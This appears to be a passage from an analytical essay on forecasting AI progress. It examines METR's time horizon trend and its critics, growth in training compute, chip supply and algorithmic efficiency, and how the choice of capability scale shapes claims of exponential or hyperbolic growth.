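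ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, the measured human times for those tasks would be too short and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate, but METR has not published the data needed to test for this bias.

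Doubling the time horizon may also take more improvement at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but the horizon may have grown faster than the models' underlying ability between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, when frontier models crossed the easier range.

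### Random drift around the trend

METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling tasks and attempts thousands of times and refitting the trend each time. The set of models stays the same, so an interval of 107 to 161 days shows how much the doubling time might change with different tasks. It does not account for the possibility that the next few models will land far from the line because, for example, a new training method worked unusually well or a data centre opened late.

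Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, offer a way to include this. They studied 53 technologies whose costs had tended to fall exponentially, and treated each as a random walk with drift. In the simplest version, the logarithm of the level, y, changes every year by a constant μ plus a random shock:

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + shock

The shocks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. Unlike an error around a fixed line, a shock has a permanent effect, because each year's growth starts from where the last year ended.

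Suppose a forecaster has m years of data. The natural estimate of μ is the total change in y divided by m, and the forecast for τ years ahead is the latest level plus τ times that estimate. It can go wrong in two ways:

- **Future shocks.** There will be τ of them, each with variance K², so together they add a variance of K²·τ.
- **Error in the slope.** The estimate of μ is off by the average of the m past shocks, which has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies this error by τ, so its variance is K²·τ²/m.

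Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

variance of the forecast error = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms, one for future shocks and one for error in the estimated slope, are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. In shorter forecasts, most of the error comes from future shocks, and its typical size grows with the square root of the forecast distance. In longer forecasts, most of it comes from the slope, and its size grows almost in proportion to the distance.

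The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) if K is one doubling, meaning that growth in a typical year differs from the trend by about one doubling. The figures in brackets give the same error as a multiple of the level.

| Length of record | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 6 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 doublings (2.3x) | 2.7 doublings (6.7x) | 4.9 doublings (30x) |
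| 6 years | 1.1 doublings (2.1x) | 2.1 doublings (4.4x) | 3.5 doublings (11x) |
| Slope known exactly | 1 doubling (2x) | 1.7 doublings (3.3x) | 2.4 doublings (5.5x) |

A three-year forecast of the time horizon based on a two-year record would typically be too high or too low by a factor of nearly seven, which is about a year of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Fitting only the most recent models may give a slope that suits current conditions better, but the error in that slope is larger.

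One doubling a year is a plausible value for K, but nobody can measure it well from so few models. The estimate from the six models in the earlier example is about 1.3 doublings, which is probably too high because it includes errors in measuring each horizon. In Farmer and Lafond's full model, part of each shock also carries over into the following year. If good years tend to follow good years, long-range forecast errors are larger than those in the table.

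Assuming a random walk also changes where a forecast starts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above METR's earlier trend line. If models scatter independently around a fixed line, the forecaster should expect its successors to fall back to that line. In a random walk, the lead is permanent, so the forecast starts from the level of Opus 4.6. The right starting point is probably somewhere between the two, since part of the lead may be measurement error and part a real advance that later models will keep.

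### Objections to the tasks

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic because all can be scored automatically, none involves working with other people or AI agents, and few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues had rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation is novel or changes in real time. On the messier half, no model they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result.

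Kwa and colleagues at METR found that each extra point of messiness lowered models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates still improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the other half, which is good evidence for the slope of the trend within the range METR tested. But no task scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and they rate writing a good research paper at between 9 and 15, so the comparison doesn't cover the kind of work that forecasters care about most.

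Automatic scoring can also overstate what models can do. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. Models did poorly on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

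Witkin's second complaint is about the human timings. He calculates that METR had about three successful timings per HCAST task, from people it found mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR also paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, although they could earn bonuses for finishing quickly. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers of METR's own code to fix the same problems. METR therefore says that a 2-hour task would take 2 hours for a new hire or a freelancer, rather than for someone who knows the project. This gap is a serious objection to reading a horizon as hours of an experienced employee's work, but it affects the doubling time only if it differs between long and short tasks.

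Witkin also suspects that models have memorised some answers, since about 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions. Barry repeated the analysis without the tasks that METR had made public, which included 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the new analysis excluded its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine. The test does not fully address Witkin's concern, because it removed a smaller share of HCAST than the 34% with public solutions.

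Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects to the 50% bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026 after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, he argues that unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI and that a chart of 50% success does not address it. He adds that the chart covers only software, and that something that has doubled several times may not keep doubling, just as a baby that doubles its weight in four months does not continue at that rate into adulthood.

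METR had conceded much of this in January. In the note on limitations, Kwa writes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand every shorter task to the AI. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and well under 1% of those tasks could contain errors.

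METR defends the 50% bar mainly by arguing that a stricter one gives the same trend. In the original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. But the gap between the two horizons has widened in recent models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. For Opus 4.6, a year later, Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon of 12 hours. On those two models alone, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.3 months and the 80% horizon every 5.4. Some of the gap is an artefact, since a fitted curve that is too shallow raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon, but Marcus's objection is stronger now than it was in 2025.

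Companies' records of their own work can help check both the choice of tasks and the bar for success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' real tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. Fitting METR's curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October horizon is shorter than the one METR measured for GPT-5 in 2025, but the growth since March implies a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's.

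The same calculation shows very little growth in the 80% horizon, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, but it extrapolates the curve well below the task lengths that OpenAI's figures cover. Ramez Naam similarly finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in OpenAI's data for June to October, the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

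## Growth in AI compute and efficiency

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AI Impacts, a research group that reproduced the estimate, gives the fitted value as 3.43 months, equivalent to 11-fold growth a year. Training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold in about five years. Under Moore's law, with chips doubling in power every 18 months, it would have grown 12-fold.

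Later data showed much slower growth. According to Human Progress, a website that collects long-run statistics, the training compute of notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010. Even between two record-setting systems, the doubling time was about five months. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in 2023, used 100 million times as much compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made neural networks famous in 2012. OpenAI's trend would have predicted a 380-billion-fold increase over those 11 years, nearly 4,000 times the actual increase.

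OpenAI plotted selected systems that were well known and had used a lot of compute for their time. This selection favours outliers, and one outlier can change the slope of a short record. A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings. If the last system had used ten times as much compute as an ordinary leading model of its day, removing that excess would leave 14.9 doublings and lengthen the doubling time from 3.4 months to 4.2.

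Developers could also raise spending quickly at first because early training runs were cheap. If a dollar buys 1.5x more compute each year, spending on the largest run has to grow about 7.5x a year for its compute to grow 11x. At that pace, if the largest run cost $1 million in 2018, the largest run in 2026 would have cost $10 trillion.

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch's 2024 estimate for the period since 2010 was 4–5x a year, as Heffernan notes in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*.

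Average growth of 5x a year is weak evidence about 2026. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5x a year, the record would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Larger runs may exist, since developers rarely publish their training compute.

Training compute can also stall while a developer's total compute keeps growing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how this happened with GPT-5, which used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much as the last, and another such step would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, and it could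 improve its models with less compute by training them to reason.

### Chips sold and chips in service

Forecasters therefore also track the total supply of AI chips. They can measure the computing power of the chips sold each quarter (a flow) or of all chips sold so far (a stock).

The amount of new AI computing capacity added worldwide has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). That is growth of 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

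In November, Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* examined the stock of all chips sold. The stock's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6x in a year, but its peak computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, rose only 2.6x, close to the flow's 2.5x. The gap between 2.5x and 4.6x therefore comes mostly from the unit of measurement.

Li's index of agent capacity estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent has 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. Performance on such requests depends on the size and speed of the chip's memory and its links to other chips, as well as its arithmetic speed. The technology site ixbt.com reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that Nvidia's GB300 chip has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200. These figures are calculated, and when Epoch AI ran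 a real model on the GB300, throughput was about half the predicted level.

A flow and a stock do grow at different speeds after a change of pace. Let S be the stock and F the yearly sales, and ignore retired chips. The stock's growth rate is s = F/S. If sales grow at rate g, this ratio grows at rate g − s, so:

ds/dt = s·(g − s)

When the stock grows faster than sales, the bracket is negative and the stock's growth slows. It keeps slowing until s equals g.

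In the example below, sales have grown 6x a year for a long time and then slow abruptly to 2.5x. The units are arbitrary.

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Stock at year's end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 6x | 600 | 6x |
| 1 | 1,250 | 2.5x | 1,850 | 3.1x |
| 2 | 3,125 | 2.5x | 4,975 | 2.7x |
| 3 | 7,813 | 2.5x | 12,788 | 2.6x |
| 4 | 19,531 | 2.5x | 32,319 | 2.5x |

Growth in the stock would slow for four years, even though sales growth changed only once. The adjustment is still fairly quick because, at these growth rates, most of the stock is less than a year old.

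Agent capacity is probably early in such an adjustment. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3x as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so unless sales growth picks up, growth in the stock will fall from 4.6x towards 3.3x. Epoch AI also expects a slowdown because Nvidia's next platform should raise agent capacity per chip only about 2.2-fold, after the move from the H200 to the GB300 raised it eightfold.

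Published figures sometimes confuse these quantities. Epoch AI earlier reported that total computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, but it had fitted that trend to quarterly sales, and the 2023 surge raised the result. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, applies the nine-month doubling time to the number of chips and projects that today's 20 million will become about 200 million by the end of 2028. That doubling time is for computing power, which grows partly because chips get better. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), found that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6x a year. If the world's stock followed the same pattern, 20 million chips would become about 60 million by then.

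### Spending, better chips and longer runs

Growth in the computing power sold each quarter comes from higher spending and from more compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, which doubles it every 1.7 years. The rise came in a spurt. Compute per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures separates the two factors:

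| Period | Spending on chips | Compute per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to late 2024 | 2.5x | 1.4x | 3.6x |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.8x |

The first row is slightly too high because the data for some manufacturers begin only in 2024. Even so, growth came mainly from extra spending in the first year and more from better chips in the second. A forecast that extends the second year's growth assumes that new chips will keep improving as much as Blackwell did.

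A training run can also use more compute by lasting longer. Heffernan reports that, in Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute since 2018, the number of chips grew about 1.7x a year, the length of runs 1.5x and the speed of each chip 1.4x. These multiply to about 3.6x a year. That is less than the 5x a year for language models, a narrower group measured since 2020.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at this pace. Leaked figures cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. Five years of growth at 1.5x a year would extend that to about two years, and a competitor could start much later with better chips and methods and still finish first. If runs stopped getting longer while the other two factors kept growing, training compute would grow 2.4x a year instead of 3.6x, and its doubling time would lengthen from 6.5 to 9.6 months.

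### Algorithmic efficiency

According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.8x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reached a similar figure, 3.5x a year, by a different method. They first estimated how much extra training compute lengthens a model's time horizon when the algorithms stay the same, by comparing small and large models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A 1% increase in compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45%. They then estimated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce METR's trend, and attributed the growth that physical compute could not explain to algorithms.

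For example, using round numbers, a seven-month doubling time is a growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.45 gives a growth rate of about 2.6 for effective compute. If physical compute grew 4x a year, it contributed 1.4 of this. The remaining 1.2 or so equals growth of about 3.4x a year.

The result depends heavily on the first step. The same calculation would give 1.8x a year if a 1% increase in compute lengthened the horizon by 0.6%, and 7.5x if it lengthened the horizon by 0.35%. Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval runs from about 1.9x to 37x, and they advise caution because they tested only two families.

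Researchers also disagree about which kind of performance to hold fixed. Many estimates, including a well-known one from 2024 by Anson Ho and colleagues, use pretraining loss, which is easy to compare across models but misses improvements from later stages of training. Whitfill and colleagues use time horizons and count the inclusion of these later gains as an advantage, but their estimate is also subject to every problem with measuring time horizons.

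A single yearly figure is also based on the assumption that a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale, but some methods may save more in larger runs. For example, a method might match the old one with a tenth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a twentieth in a run of 10²⁶. Measured efficiency would then rise partly because training runs had grown, and it would rise more slowly if compute growth slowed.

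### The price of a fixed level of performance

The fastest trend in this area is the fall in prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, halving about every 3.2 months. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

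In their main example, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

The 13x figure measures how quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper each year, not how quickly frontier capability grows. It could stay at 13 even if nobody ever built a better model. Meanwhile, the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5x a year since 2020.

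Prices also depend on competition. The cost of a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the decline may be a subsidy from investors. Because cheaper chips are one cause of falling prices, a forecaster who multiplies the 13-fold decline by growth in compute per dollar counts the same improvement twice.

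### Limits on compute growth

Compute cannot keep growing several-fold a year without taking up a growing share of the economy. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had capital expenditures of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months of that year, their investment equalled 2.3% of US GDP, although some of it went abroad. If that share kept growing by 118% a year, it would reach about 24% in 2029.

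Companies can borrow for a while, and AI revenue has grown faster than investment. But four of the five now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and investors.

Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's consumption at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. Heffernan cites energy efficiency gains of about 1.34x a year for leading AI supercomputers. If computing power grew 2.5x a year and efficiency 1.34x, electricity use would grow 1.9x a year. From 20 gigawatts, it would reach roughly 450 gigawatts in five years, close to the average consumption of the United States today.

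The bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Data centres take years to plan and build, so the largest sites grow in steps. According to Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But Cottier expects no site to be meaningfully larger than the current leader until the second half of 2027. Developers can link several sites for one training run, with some loss of efficiency.

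A single company's computing power can grow faster than the industry's for a time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. If the industry's total grew 2.5x a year, OpenAI's share rose 1.6x a year. At that rate, a company that started with 10% of the world's compute would have all of it within five years, so its growth would have to slow to the industry's rate before then.

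Serving users also competes with research for compute. If a developer's compute grows 4x in a year while the share available for research falls from a half to a third, its research compute grows only 2.7x.

### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of what happens to time horizons if compute growth slows. It has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

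The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which combines training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A. E is the compute used for experiments. The constant λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how much harder new improvements become as algorithms get better.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. It follows that:

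growth rate of horizon = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. If ε is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They infer that ε is constant because the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates until 2025. The Llama and Qwen models give this some support. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but it levels off slightly among the largest models.

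The most debatable assumption is that experiments need only compute. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems doing research speed up progress without extra chips. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but this version still leaves out research done by AI.

One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, reported in September 2025, which imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. It projects that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than under simple extrapolation.

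The delay grows with the number of doublings left when the slowdown begins. If each doubling takes 14 months instead of 7, a milestone two doublings away is delayed by 14 months, and one twelve doublings away by seven years. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, the model's delays lengthen, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability.

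The slowdown had not arrived by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. If compute per dollar still grows 49% a year, their compute is growing about 4.5x and 6x a year, respectively. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so their model would now predict that time horizons double every 5.5 months at OpenAI and every 4.6 months at Anthropic. METR estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023, with an interval from 3.5 to 5.3. The fit is reasonable for a crude test, since the spending figures include the cost of serving users.

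The forecast dates now look less accurate, because they started from a seven-month doubling time. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a 50% time horizon of just over 3 hours in February 2026, but METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a lower bound of 5 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at the pace METR has recently measured, AI would reach a working month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

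The projected delay at 80% reliability shrinks as well. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, about 7.2 doublings short of a month. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every 5.4 months, as it did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it reaches a month in spring 2029. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, it reaches that point about 16 months later, in summer 2030. A sharper slowdown would lengthen the delay, as would slower progress on real work, where OpenAI's records imply that the 80% horizon barely grew in 2026.

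## Capability scales and the meaning of a doubling

Compute has a physical unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), so a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses twice as much compute as one of 10²⁶ FLOP. Capability has no such unit. Researchers can often agree on which of two models is more capable, but they can't calculate a growth rate from a ranking alone. They first have to assign numbers to the models, and they can do this in more than one sensible way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that AI progress can therefore be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another.

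### Chess ratings

Ord's example is chess, where the Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If we ignore draws, a player rated R who faces an opponent rated R₀ has these odds of winning (the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss):

odds = 10^((R − R₀)/400)

On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead makes the odds of winning 10 to 1. The odds grow exponentially with the lead, so each additional 120 points or so doubles them.

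Suppose a chess program gains 100 points a year and keeps playing an opponent whose rating stays at 2400:

| Year | Program's rating | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1600 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 2000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 8 | 2400 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 2800 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 3200 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games. The rating rises in a straight line, while the odds grow exponentially, doubling about every 14 months. The chance of winning rises faster and faster until year 8 and then levels off. Ord complains that papers contrast chess, where AI supposedly improves "only linearly", with fields where it improves exponentially, when the difference may come from the choice of scale.

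Doubling is meaningful for the odds but not for the Elo rating. The odds come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength and sets the odds equal to the ratio of the two strengths. A player with zero strength loses every game, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against every opponent. Elo's zero is arbitrary, so a player with twice another's rating is not twice as good. But even on the Bradley-Terry scale, a program with a thousand times a grandmaster's strength is a thousand times as good only at winning, and it may win mostly by never making a serious mistake.

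### ECI points and hours of work

The ECI resembles an Elo rating in which the opponents are benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, predict a model's score on a benchmark as:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

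The benchmark scores do not determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves their differences, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every α also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index fixes these two models at 130 and 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points.

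Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. That equality depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. On a benchmark with an α of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, as does going from 73% to 88%. A curve with a slightly different shape would rank the models in nearly the same order but make those two gains unequal.

METR's success curve has the same form as the ECI formula. With t as the length of a task and h as the model's time horizon, it can be rewritten as:

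p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(ln h − ln t)))

In METR's model, the logarithm of the horizon takes the place of capability, and the logarithm of the task's length that of difficulty. METR's paper, later retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), describes the method as an inversion of item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. Exam designers usually infer a question's difficulty from the answers, whereas METR uses the time people need for a task as a proxy for its difficulty. METR publishes the horizon itself, h, while Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of capability, C, which corresponds to ln h. A straight line on Epoch's chart is therefore compatible with an exponential on METR's.

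Ho and colleagues checked whether the two measures really line up. They compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that a straight line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, or 13 ECI points. Multiplying by 3.69 gives a continuous growth rate of 2.03 a year for the time horizon, which means it grows 7.6x a year and doubles every 4.1 months. The 95% interval for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 5.

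The scale also affects how large a single advance looks. METR later estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes (its January estimate was 320) and that of Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. In minutes, that increase is larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Few people would call Opus 4.6 a bigger advance than everything before it, so everyday judgements of capability are probably closer to the logarithmic scale.

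Doublings of the horizon also don't all take the same improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty rises little with task length. They also gave each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore be tracking a general ability score, similar to the ECI but expressed in minutes. Nobody knows how difficulty rises with length beyond 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. Even if the models' ability rose steadily, the horizon could jump across another flat stretch or stall where difficulty rises steeply.

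### How a time horizon can become infinite

Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. Suppose an AI system succeeds at 90% of some type of task, and its success rate rises by two percentage points a year. The average number of tasks per failure is one divided by the failure rate:

| Year | Success rate | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
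| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows the hyperbola 50/(5 − t), where t is the year. The first doubling takes 2.5 years, the second 15 months and the third 7.5 months. The column reaches infinity in year 5, which means only that the system no longer fails at these tasks.

A time horizon can become infinite in much the same way. If an agent has a fixed chance p of ruining a task in each minute's worth of human work, it completes an n-minute task with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to one half when n is about 0.69/p. The 50% horizon is then 69 minutes if p is 1%, about 11.5 hours if p is 0.1%, and infinite if p is zero.

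According to Ord, an infinite METR horizon would mean only that the system does the kinds of tasks in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they are. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute. An infinite 50% horizon does not require perfect reliability. An agent that ruined 10% of tasks in the first minute and made no mistakes after that would have one, because its success rate would never fall below 90%.

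### What survives a change of scale

Some findings hold on every scale that ranks models in the same order. If one company's models reach a given level four months after another's, the gap is four months whether the level is measured in ECI points or hours. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

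A sudden change of pace also appears on both scales if the conversion between them is smooth. If B = φ(A), where φ is a smooth, rising function, then the speed of B is φ′(A) times the speed of A. The factor φ′(A) is the same just before and just after the change, so if A's speed suddenly doubles, B's does too. A gradual acceleration may disappear in the conversion, as it does when we convert a chess program's odds into a rating. And if the scale has a kink, for example where a benchmark moves from one type of task to another, steady progress can look like a sudden change.

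Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, but it cannot remove a singularity. The logarithm of the hyperbola in the last example is ln 50 − ln(5 − t), which still reaches infinity in year 5:

| Year | Tasks per failure | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 3.9 |
| 4.9 | 500 | 6.2 |
| 4.99 | 5,000 | 8.5 |
| 4.999 | 50,000 | 10.8 |

Taking the logarithm of a quantity makes its growth much slower but doesn't change the date of a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, and so does the logarithm of that. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. If there is a singularity on one measure, there is one on every similar measure at the same time, though the growth before it may be exponential on some and not on others.

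A bounded scale can remove the singularity. If A is the number of tasks per failure, the success rate is 1 − 1/A, which reaches 100% in year 5, when A becomes infinite. Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics. Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the black hole's centre remains in any coordinates. Anyone who fits a hyperbola to time horizons therefore needs to check whether the date it gives is only when AI would master the benchmark.

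### What makes a growth rate meaningful

One could object that if any rising function of a capability score ranks the models equally well, growth rates of capability are meaningless. A forecaster could make the same progress look linear, exponential or hyperbolic by choosing a different function, so the claim that "AI capability is growing exponentially" would reflect the choice of scale rather than a fact about AI.

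The objection is correct about capability in general, but it does not apply to every scale. If a scale has a stable relation to a quantity with its own units, such as compute, economic value or research speed, then a doubling on that scale predicts a definite change in that quantity. Time horizon, the ECI and pretraining loss all meet this standard only partly.

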